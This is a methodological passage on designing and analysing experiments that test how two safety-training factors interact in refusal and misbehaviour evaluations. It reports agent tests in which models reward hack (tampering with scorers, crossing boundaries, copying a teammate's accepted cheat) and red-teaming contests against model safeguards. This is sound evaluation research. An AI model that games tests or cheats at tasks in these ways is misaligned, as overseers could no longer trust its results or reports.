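A graded score distinguishes a vague answer from detailed instructions, so it can show the effect of a training factor that makes harmful replies less useful without making refusals more common. It helps less when a model refuses almost everything. In the HELM audit, a reply passed only if two AI judges both gave it the top mark on a five-point scale. On the three datasets with pass rates of 92% to 94%, at least 92% of replies therefore already had the maximum score. The StrongREJECT scores in the consistency-training experiment began at an average of 0.003, so they had equally little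 room to fall.

Many graded scores combine two traits by design. As Zhang and colleagues note, StrongREJECT makes its grade conditional on whether the model refused. If a refusal scores zero, the average score is

share of replies that comply × average harmfulness of those replies

Suppose an untreated model complies half the time, and its compliant replies have an average harmfulness of 0.8. One factor halves the compliance rate and the other halves the harmfulness of compliant replies. The average scores are 0.40 with neither factor, 0.20 with either alone and 0.10 with both. The interaction contrast is +0.10 (0.40 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10) because the second factor has less harm left to remove, even though the two factors act on separate steps. Taking logarithms removes this interaction. Reporting the compliance rate and the harmfulness of compliant replies separately also avoids it, but the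 prompts a model still answers may differ from cell to cell.

A judge's rubric puts replies in order, but the spacing between its grades is partly arbitrary, and changing it can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose refusals score 0, vague answers 1 and detailed answers 2. A model that always gives vague answers averages 1.0, and one that refuses 60% of the time and gives detailed answers 40% of the time averages 0.8. If detailed answers score 4 instead, the first model still averages 1.0 but the second averages 1.6.

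With graded scores, even a reversal in a 2×2 table might disappear if someone spaced the grades differently. Binary refusal doesn't have this problem, because changing the numbers assigned to its two outcomes while keeping their order cannot change the order of the rates. An experimenter can check whether a reversal in graded scores depends on the spacing by calculating the contrast separately for the share of replies at or above each grade. If the reversal appears at every cutoff, it doesn't.

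### The margin between refusing and complying

With access to a model's token probabilities, an experimenter can calculate how strongly it favours refusal without sampling any replies. The log-probability margin is

m = ln P(refusal text | prompt) − ln P(compliance text | prompt)

The margin has no ceiling, so a single prompt could distinguish a model that refuses 99.9% of the time from one that refuses 99.99%. Averaging margins across prompts also avoids the false interactions that come from pooling easy and hard prompts.

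The average margin can, however, give heavy weight to changes that hardly matter. If the margin equals the log-odds of refusal, a rise from 10 to 20 cuts the failure rate from one in 22,000 to one in 485 million, while a rise from −2 to +2 takes refusal from 12% to 88%. The first rise adds two and a half times as much to the average as the second.

The choice of which openings to compare can create a more serious artefact. Suppose an untreated model opens with "I can't" 90% of the time, "I'm sorry" 9% and "Sure" 1%. With safety text, preference training or both, it opens with "I'm sorry" 90% of the time, "I can't" 9% and "Sure" 1%. All four models refuse 99% of the time. But the log-probability margin between "I can't" and "Sure" is 4.50 for the untreated model and 2.20 for the other three, which gives an interaction contrast of +2.30 even though the factors changed only the wording of the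 refusal.

Adding the probabilities of many refusal openings before taking the logarithm reduces this error, but doesn't help when a model starts to refuse and then complies. Longer passages also usually get lower probabilities, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

On tests of knowledge and reasoning, results can depend on which text is scored. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, scored 18 open models on multiple-choice questions by the probability of the option's letter and by the probability of its full text. Models tended to do better on questions with particular correct answers, especially when scored by letter. In a separate analysis of 1,348 models, two models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. Excluding each model's estimated tendency to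 do better with particular answers moved the two models' ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

Both results suggest checking the margin before relying on it, though neither concerns refusal. The experimenter can do this by sampling replies to prompts with intermediate refusal rates and seeing whether the margin predicts how often each of the four models refuses.

### Failure rates under repeated sampling

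Without access to token probabilities, an experimenter can sample many replies to each prompt. If each reply fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in k replies is

F = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With 1,000 replies per prompt, a model that refuses 99.9% of the time fails at least once on 63% of prompts, compared with 9.5% for a model that refuses 99.99% of the time.

The formula assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. If a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, q is also 0.1%, but F stays at 0.1% however many replies the experimenter collects, so repeated sampling adds no room to see an interaction. The experimenter can therefore use how quickly F grows with k to learn how widely failures are spread across prompts, which can't be determined from the average rate alone.

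Failures under attack also cluster by attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the strongest of 24 models to 11.4% against the weakest. The tracker also gives totals of 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with a success rate of 2.8%. That averages more than 1,200 attempts per person. If everyone had made that many attempts, each equally likely to succeed, practically everyone would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Either skill varied enormously or a small group made most of the attempts.

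An interaction is easier to interpret in the average failure rate per reply than in F, because F depends on k as well as on the model. Halloran's strict refusal rate, which required ten refusals out of ten, also depended on k.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Tests of conversations and agents often score a run by the model's worst behavior in it. UK AISI, for example, uses an automated monitor that labels whether a model cheated at any point in a run. If a model behaves acceptably on each turn with probability s, and turns are independent, the probability that it completes n turns without a failure is sⁿ.

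Because of this, two factors can look redundant when measured per turn but jointly necessary when measured over a whole run. Suppose an untreated model fails on half its turns, and each factor divides its failure rate by ten, whether or not the other is present. The table shows the share of runs without a failure.

| Turns in the run | Neither | Either alone | Both | Contrast in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
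| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | −40.5 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 59.9% | 95.1% | −24.5 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 90.5% | +18.8 |
| 50 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 77.8% | +62.4 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 60.6% | +59.4 |

The second factor seems to add almost nothing to the first on a single turn, but over 100 turns each factor seems useless without the other. The models and their behaviour on each turn are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the length of the run.

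The two factors do interact when the outcome is whether a whole run stays free of failures. By the sufficient-cause bound, at least 62% of 50-turn runs stay free of failures with both factors but not with either one alone. But each factor alone still prevents nine in ten failures. Tests of ability have the same ambiguity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the choice of metric can determine whether a model's abilities appear to emerge suddenly.

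Raising s to the power n is a strictly increasing transformation, so it cannot create a reversal or remove one. A further transformation can undo its effect on the contrast. If P is the share of runs without a failure,

ln(−ln P) = ln n + ln(−ln s)

On the complementary log-log scale, a run of n turns adds ln n to every cell, and these terms cancel in the interaction contrast. The way the test combines turns therefore justifies this scale, but only if turns within a cell are independent and the model is equally likely to give in on each one. A model that has already given in may be more likely to do so again, and some runs may be harder than others.

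Keeping the labels for individual turns avoids that assumption. AISI's monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so an experimenter can compare the failure rate per action with the share of runs that contain a failure. The rate of first failures at each turn is also useful, because it excludes later failures that an earlier one may have caused.

### Harder prompts

The audit of HELM Safety suggests the simplest way to leave more room to see an interaction: use prompts that more models fail, such as HarmBench's. But harder prompts can change what the test measures. Requests embedded in a longer scenario test a slightly different trait than direct requests do, and a jailbreak may test whether a model understands an unusual format.

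Prompts designed to defeat safeguards don't always lower the refusal rate. Mistral-7B, one of the four models in the harm-gap study, refused 38% of plain harmful prompts and 91% of reformatted ones. Its refusal rate on benign prompts also rose, from 1% to 63%, so much of the increase came from something other than greater alertness to harm. Reformatting the prompts to avoid a ceiling effect would have pushed this model's refusal rate closer to the ceiling.

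Choosing hard prompts by looking for failures can also create a false interaction. Suppose two factors have no effect, and each of the four models always answers its own random 10% of harmful prompts and refuses the rest. If the experimenter keeps only the prompts that the fully trained model answered, that model now refuses 0% and the other three still refuse about 90%. The interaction contrast is −90 points, entirely because of the selection. Using a separate model to choose the prompts, or choosing them before training any of the four, prevents this.

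Reporting scores separately for several levels of difficulty is more informative than using one hard test set. Scores at some levels are likely to be far from the floor and ceiling in all four cells, and the experimenter can see whether the pattern depends on difficulty.

### Agent tests

Current models differ much more in how they behave as agents than in how often they refuse plain harmful requests. Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task, and averaged each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

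A wide spread between finished models shows that a test can register large differences, though it doesn't guarantee that a pair of training factors will produce them. An experimenter could also adjust the conditions until the rates are near the middle of the scale. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A training factor would have room to raise or lower the 33% rate, but it could raise the 94% rate by at most six percentage points.

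Those results also cover networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A training factor that stops one agent from cheating may therefore stop several others from copying it. The overall cheating rate depends on both how often agents start cheating and how often others copy them, so two factors could interact in that rate when one affects starting and the other affects copying.

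Agent runs are expensive, so estimates tend to be imprecise. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would give an interval that wide. With 140 runs in each of four cells and rates near 50%, an experimenter would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it were about 24 percentage points or larger.

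Agent tests also probably don't measure a single trait. The scenarios in Gray Swan's test include tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and a model might do one without the other. Newer Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models but were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Ability is another confounder. An agent has to understand a task well enough to find the cheat, and a small research model may be unable to. Its cheating rate would then be near zero for reasons unrelated to alignment, and a training factor that improved its general ability could appear to make it less honest. Kearns found that the main statistical factor extracted from a collection of ability tests appeared to be a proxy for model size. An experimenter can guard against confounding by ability by also recording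 how often each of the four models completes the tasks honestly.

### Refusal after later training

Measuring refusal again after a fixed amount of further training can reveal differences that a ceiling had hidden, as it may have done in the OLMo experiment. The amount has to be large enough to move some models well below 100%, but small enough that they don't all fall to the floor.

Refusal measured after later training depends on both how strongly the model refused to begin with and how much each training step weakens refusal. A factor could improve one without the other. Recording refusal at several points during the later training helps to separate them. The experimenter could then use the number of steps until refusal falls to 50%, which compares every model at the steepest part of the curve. However, whether this metric shows an interaction can still depend on the scale. If the four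 models take 100, 200, 200 and 400 steps, the interaction contrast is +100 in steps but zero in the logarithm of steps.

A model can refuse less without becoming less safe. Later training lowered Tülu's refusal of reformatted harmful prompts by 5 points and of benign ones by 31, so the change was mostly an improvement. This metric therefore needs benign prompts as much as the ordinary refusal rate does.

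The table compares the metrics for an experiment on two training factors. Adding benign prompts to an ordinary refusal test is probably the easiest improvement, since it needs no new scoring method.

| Metric | Room to move | One trait? | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary refusal, plain prompts | Little for most current models | Nearly, if the prompts are of one kind | Ceiling makes factors look redundant |
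| Harm gap | More, mostly from benign prompts | No, mixes discrimination with general caution | General caution can produce a reversal |
| Graded harmfulness | More if models often comply, little if they refuse | No, mixes refusal with the harmfulness of answers | Results depend on the spacing of grades |
| Log-probability margin | No ceiling or floor | Only if the chosen text represents refusal well | Changes in wording look like changes in propensity |
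| Any failure in repeated samples | More if failures are spread across prompts | As for the underlying test | Pattern changes with the number of samples |
| All-or-nothing score over a run | More for models that rarely fail on a turn | Depends on what counts as a failure | Long runs create apparent conjunction |
| Harder prompts | Usually more | Less certain, since difficulty can add new demands | Choosing prompts by one model's failures biases the contrast |
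| Agent tests | A lot for many models, little for the best | Doubtful, and ability matters | Few runs, and failures can spread between agents |
| Refusal after later training | More with a suitable dose | No, mixes initial strength with durability | Pattern changes with the dose |

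## How should an experiment on interacting factors be designed and analysed?

Even with a metric that leaves room in all four cells, an experimenter must decide what kind of interaction to look for, how many models to train and how to analyse the results. Most of these decisions are convincing only if the experimenter makes them before seeing any results.

### State the claim first

"The two factors work together" is too vague to test. It could mean that their effects on a latent propensity are more than additive, that together they prevent more failures than their separate effects would predict, or that the model refuses some prompts only when both are present. Each of these claims must be tested on its own scale. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful prompts with neither factor, 30% with either one alone and 55% with both.

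| Claim | Refusal rate with both factors must be | Verdict at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on a propensity, measured in log-odds, are more than additive | Above 62.3% | No, the contrast is −0.30 |
| Together, the factors cut failures by more than the product of their separate effects | Above 45.6% | Yes, the contrast is +0.19 in the log failure rate, sign reversed |
| Some prompts need both factors | Above 60%, or above 50% if neither factor ever turns a refusal into compliance | Only with the extra assumption, for at least 5% of prompts |

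An experimenter who calculated all three could report a negative interaction, a positive one, or a group of prompts that need both factors. The plan should therefore name one of the three calculations as the main test.

*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) illustrates the choice of scale with a school that texts the parents of students who miss homework. A researcher asks whether the messages help strong students less. If the question is how many more students will get an A, the ceiling matters, because strong students would have got an A anyway. If grades are only a proxy for involvement, the ceiling hides the effect the researcher wants to measure. An alignment researcher faces the same choice between measuring effects on the refusal rate and on the propensity behind it.

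The plan should also specify how to handle a training run that fails to learn the intended behaviour. Dropping such a run after seeing its score changes one cell but not the other three, which can create an interaction.

### Pilot the prompts without selecting on chance

The next step is to find prompts on which no cell comes close to 0% or 100%. If each factor helps both with and without the other, the untreated model has the lowest rate and the fully treated model the highest, so a pilot needs to test only those two. Rates of about 30% and 70% leave room for an interaction in either direction and give more precise log-odds estimates than rates near the ceiling.

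Choosing individual prompts by their pilot results can leave the experiment near the ceiling because of regression to the mean. Suppose a model refuses every prompt with a probability of 90%. The experimenter collects five replies to each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the prompts with two or three refusals. By chance, about 81 prompts qualify, with a pilot refusal rate of 58%. In new replies to the same prompts, the rate returns to 90%.

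Reusing the pilot replies as data for one cell would create a false interaction. Even with new replies, the pilot model's lasting weaknesses could create one, as described earlier. It is therefore safest to choose whole categories of prompts, based on pilot models from separate training runs.

The same caution applies to choosing measures. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable could protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack. An automated auditor could score conversations on 38 dimensions, and the team kept the eight that were relevant to misalignment and on which models scored differently. This removes dimensions with no room to show a difference. But if the team selected dimensions using the same models it later compared, the selection also favours dimensions on which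 those models differed by chance. The selection probably didn't determine the direction of the main result, because the models trained on the documents also scored worse on two evaluations adapted from earlier work.

### Use at least three doses of each factor

With three doses of each factor, the experimenter can use the double-cancellation check, which can rule out additivity on every increasing scale even when both factors always help. The doses might be zero, 50 million and 500 million tokens of safety text, and three different numbers of answer pairs for preference training.

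If the two factors' doses are evenly matched, the table can fail the check by chance. Suppose that each step up in either factor adds the same amount to the latent propensity, and that the factors don't interact. The three comparisons in the check are then exact ties. For example, a model with one step of safety text has the same propensity as a model with one step of preference training. Measured rates will still differ slightly, and if the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the table will fail the check in a quarter of experiments. Making one factor's steps larger avoids the ties, but it also makes a real violation harder to produce.

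More training runs are a better remedy. In the earlier 3×3 example, all three comparisons depended on gaps of 5 points. If rates have a standard deviation of 3 points across runs of the same recipe, one run per cell gets all three comparisons in the right order about 68% of the time, and four runs per cell do so about 97% of the time. These figures ignore the extra error from testing a limited number of prompts. A formal test, such as Dunn and Anderson's, can then show whether the violation is larger than chance would explain.

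### Treat the training run as the unit

A claim about a training recipe describes what usually happens when someone follows it, so its precision depends mainly on the number of training runs. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on coding problems with exploitable tests. They did five runs per condition without the documents and four per condition with them.

The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart come from evaluation samples pooled across runs, which they note can underestimate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduced each run to a single misalignment score. Among the models that learned to reward hack, scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

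If the documents made no difference, every way of dividing the nine scores into a group of four and a group of five would be equally likely. There are 126 ways, and the actual one produced the largest difference, so the p-value was 1/126, or 0.008. This was the lowest possible value, however many conversations the auditor scored. With three runs in each of two conditions, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so the difference would not be significant at the 5% level even if every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other.

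The comparison covers only two of the four cells, so it doesn't test for an interaction. The documents had already raised misalignment before the reinforcement learning, mainly on one evaluation, and the models trained on them might have kept that disadvantage even if the later training affected them no more than the others. The difference remained when the team dropped that evaluation (p = 0.016), which makes this explanation less likely. A direct test would compare run-level scores in all four cells.

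Sharing pretraining runs between cells can reduce the cost. A 3×3 experiment with four runs per cell needs 36 finished models but only 12 pretraining runs, because each pretrained model can go through all three versions of preference training. Sharing also improves precision. If one pretrained model refuses 3 points more than usual both before and after preference training, the 3 points cancel in the interaction contrast. An unusual response to preference training doesn't cancel, so the experimenter still needs several pretraining runs. Repeating only the later stages, as Lu and colleagues did with three seeds, can't show how much this response varies between pretrained models.

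### Why thousands of prompts can't replace more runs

If σ is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs per cell and n is the number of prompts per run, then for four cells with rates near p

standard error of the contrast ≈ 2 × √(σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn))

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. The next table uses σ = 3 points and rates near 50%, and treats all replies and runs as independent. The last column shows the interaction that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting.

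| Runs per cell | Prompts per run | Standard error, points | Smallest detectable interaction, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.1 | 17 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 6.0 | 17 |
| 4 | 100 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 4 | 400 | 3.9 | 11 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5 | 7 |

Four runs with 100 prompts each are slightly more precise than one run with unlimited prompts. The table somewhat understates the smallest interaction that a small experiment can detect, because it treats σ as known. Even four runs per cell give only a rough estimate of σ.

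Variants of the same prompt have a similar limitation. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 maths problems in 15 languages, with 20 variants of each problem that changed details such as names and numbers. Going from 10 to 20 variants reduced the standard error of a model's score by only 3%, and adding more could have reduced it by at most another 3.4%. Differences between the underlying problems accounted for 93% of the variance, so halving the error would take about 400 problems. An experimenter should expect 20 versions of one harmful request to provide much less information than 20 different requests.

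### Why an interaction needs more data than a main effect

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains the difference with a balanced experiment. If N is the total number of observations and σ is the standard deviation of each one, the standard errors are

- main effect: 2σ/√N
- interaction: 4σ/√N

The main effect compares one half of the data with the other half. The interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the data, so its standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, and detecting it with the same reliability takes 4², or 16, times as much data.

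The factor of 16 depends on the pattern. Each row below has an average effect of 20 points.

| Effect of the first factor without the second | Effect with the second | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 25 points | 10 points | 16 times |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 0 points | 40 points | 40 points | The same |

Clear conjunctive dependence is therefore no harder to detect than the average effect, but detecting a modest change in a factor's effect takes many more runs. With σ = 3 points between runs and 400 prompts per run, the formula gives one or two runs per cell for an average effect of 10 points. For an interaction of 5 points, it gives about 19 runs per cell, or 76 finished models in total.

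An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When such an experiment finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only overestimates are large enough to be significant. A significant interaction from a small experiment is therefore an unreliable measure of how strongly the factors depend on each other.

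Comparing the significance of two effects is no substitute for estimating the difference between them. Suppose safety text raises refusal by 10 points with preference training and by 5 points without it, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the experiment provides little evidence of an interaction.

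### What the regression coefficient measures

For a yes-or-no outcome, the experimenter can extend the earlier mixed-effects regression by adding a term for the training run:

log-odds of refusal = b + uⱼ + vᵣ + s·S + t·T + d·S·T

The new term, vᵣ, is the deviation of run r from its recipe's average. The other terms are unchanged, so d is still the interaction in log-odds. Without vᵣ, the regression would treat 400 replies from one model as 400 independent tests of the recipe. If several finished models share a pretraining run, that run needs its own term too. With only three or four runs per cell, the regression can't estimate well how much runs vary, and a simpler analysis with one score per run is easier to check.

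Researchers often mistake d for the interaction in probabilities. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the two differ in size and can have opposite signs. They found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in models of this general kind. Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that none of these articles interpreted the coefficient correctly.

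For a prompt and a run with average baselines, the interaction in probabilities is

F(b + s + t + d) − F(b + s) − F(b + t) + F(b), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose each factor alone adds 2.20 to the log-odds and the interaction coefficient d is +0.5, so the factors strengthen each other on this scale. If the baseline rate is 50%, it rises to 90% with either factor alone and 99.3% with both, and the interaction is −30.7 percentage points. If the baseline is 10%, the same coefficients give an interaction of +3.7 points. A significance test of d therefore doesn't test the interaction in probabilities, which needs its own standard error. To calculate the interaction in the overall refusal rate, the experimenter should compute the four probabilities for every prompt and then average them.

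Psychologists tend to interpret the interaction coefficient, whereas Rohrer and Arslan quote an editorial comment in *American Sociological Review* against drawing conclusions from it. Simonsohn recommends the coefficient for basic research, calling the interaction it captures "conceptual" and the part that comes from the bend in the curve "mechanical". This works only if the assumed curve is right.

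It is therefore best to report the contrast in both percentage points and log-odds, with an interval for each, and to say which of the two tests the original claim. Publishing the number of refusals and failures for each run would let readers try other scales.

### Graded scores and perfect scores

For graded harmfulness scores, an ordinal regression models the log-odds that a reply is at or above each grade. It uses only the order of the grades, so the result doesn't depend on whether a detailed answer counts as 2 or 4. The usual version assumes that a factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every grade, which the experimenter can check by fitting each cutoff separately. *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models* (Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd) extends Ai and Norton's point to ordinal models, so the interaction in the probability of a particular grade, such as a detailed harmful answer,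 again needs a separate calculation.

When a cell has no failures, penalised regression keeps estimates finite by pulling extreme values toward moderate ones. But in a 2×2 table with no other terms, Firth's method, a common version, is equivalent to adding 0.5 to every count, so it has the same weakness as that correction.

Bayesian regression makes the added information explicit. Suppose the first three refusal rates are 50%, 90% and 90%, which we treat as exact, and the model with both factors refuses all 400 prompts. If the prior distribution for the interaction is normal and centred on zero, the most probable interaction in log-odds is

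- 1.3 with a prior standard deviation of 1
- 2.5 with a prior standard deviation of 2.5
- 4.7 with a prior standard deviation of 10

The interaction is positive each time, but its size depends largely on the prior. An experimenter should report results under several priors and claim only what holds under all of them.

### Two worked checks

Multilingual GSM-Symbolic tests ability, not alignment, but it checked for a ceiling in a way that alignment researchers could copy. It analysed 46 model configurations in 15 languages and found that larger models' scores depended less on how much text in a language was available online. The interaction between model size and language resources was −0.265 log-odds per standard deviation of each. But a quarter of the 690 combinations of model and language scored above 90%, so larger models might have narrowed the gap between high- and low-resource languages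 only because they had reached the ceiling in the high-resource ones.

| Data kept | Combinations above 90% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 configurations | 171 | −0.265 |
| 29 that scored below 95% in English | 12 | −0.205 |
| 20 that scored below 90% in English | 0 | −0.188 |
| All combinations of 90% or less | 0 | −0.245 |

When Enevoldsen and colleagues kept only the 20 weaker configurations, the interaction shrank by 29% but remained highly significant. They conclude that a ceiling explains a quarter to a third of the original estimate. They don't rely on the last row, because dropping a score for being high biases the estimate. They prefer to filter out whole models, although this filter still uses each model's English score, which is part of the data.

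The interaction may also have shrunk because the filter removed the strongest models and the interaction is really weaker among those that remain. Log-odds already stretch the scale near 100%, so a ceiling would distort them mainly if something kept even perfect reasoners below 100%, such as ambiguous questions or answers in the wrong format. The check makes a pure ceiling effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that the interaction would still appear on a different scale.

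In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open models and one closed model to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items, then tested 738 pairs of identity labels for interactions. The models generally attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. This could have been a ceiling effect, or a result of treating the answers as evenly spaced numbers.

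The team changed only the two labels in otherwise identical descriptions and also fitted ordinal models to each item. Both checks gave an interaction in the same direction, and the team concluded that neither a ceiling nor the numeric coding explained it. The ordinal models are the relevant evidence for that conclusion, because the matched descriptions use the same answer scale and would hit the same ceiling. The matched descriptions do rule out other differences between the people described. When the team reworded every prompt, the effect on anxiety weakened or disappeared in most language models, so an alignment experiment should use several wordings too.

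The team also measured how often different tests detect false interactions. They built 150 artificial datasets from the models' answers, keeping the effect of each label but removing all interactions. A common rule in bias audits flags a combination of labels if the model's treatment of it is further from the average than its treatment of either label alone. Combined with a test that shuffles all the labels, this rule produced an average of 66.1 false detections per dataset. The team's own test, which compares each combination with an additive prediction and keeps the labels' separate effects in its simulated data, averaged 0.09.

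Alignment researchers can easily make the same mistake. If a model with two safety methods does better than models with either one alone, each method helps when the other is present. That would also be true if their effects added up, so it doesn't show that the methods interact. Shuffling scores among all four cells doesn't test the interaction either, because it removes the methods' separate effects along with any interaction.

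Rounding can also create interactions. In the team's example, a hidden score is 2.2 and each of two labels adds 0.2. With one label the recorded answer stays at 2, but with both the score reaches 2.6 and the answer becomes 3. When the team rounded artificial answers to the questionnaire's categories, their test flagged at least one false interaction in 20% of datasets, compared with a target of 5%. When they made the expected answers exactly additive but kept the rounded noise, the rate fell to 4.7%. The test was therefore working correctly, and rounding had created real interactions on the answer scale.

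The 20% figure excludes detections where Rahul and colleagues expected rounding alone to create a visible interaction. They fixed the cutoff for this in their code in advance, but their registered plan didn't mention it. Under that plan, every detection counts as false, which gives 40%. They report both figures.

A yes-or-no refusal label is an even coarser form of rounding. Before training any models, an experimenter can simulate the study with realistic main effects, variation between runs and judge errors, but no interaction on the chosen scale. If the planned analysis finds an interaction in much more than 5% of the simulations, the experimenter should change the analysis or the prompts.

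### Which conclusions the results permit

The table assumes that the experimenter has enough training runs to distinguish the pattern from chance, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| All four cells are near 100% | Failures are rare on these prompts with or without the factors. The result says almost nothing about an interaction. |
| The model with both factors does better than either single-factor model | Each factor helps when the other is present. Their effects may simply add up. |
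| Refusal is low with neither factor and near 100% in the other three cells | Either factor is enough for many prompts of this difficulty. Their effects on a latent propensity may still add up. |
| The rate with both factors is higher than the two single-factor rates added together | In some cases, refusal needs both factors. The mechanism remains unknown. |
| Both factors help throughout, and the contrast has the same sign in percentage points and log-odds | The factors interact on both scales. Another increasing scale could remove the interaction. |
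| Both factors help throughout, and the contrast has opposite signs on the two scales | The answer depends on the claim that the experimenter chose in advance. |
| The contrast is near zero with a narrow interval | The effects are close to additive on that scale. Some prompts may still need both factors. |
| The contrast is near zero with a wide interval | The experiment is inconclusive. |
| A factor's effect reverses, and the reversal recurs across independent runs of every stage that the factors change | The factors interact in the measured rate on every increasing scale. This extends to a latent propensity only if the metric tracks a single trait. |
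| A factor's effect reverses, but each cell has only one run | The interaction is worth testing with more runs. |
| A 3×3 table fails double cancellation by more than chance would explain | No increasing scale makes the rates additive. This extends to a latent propensity only if the metric tracks a single trait. |
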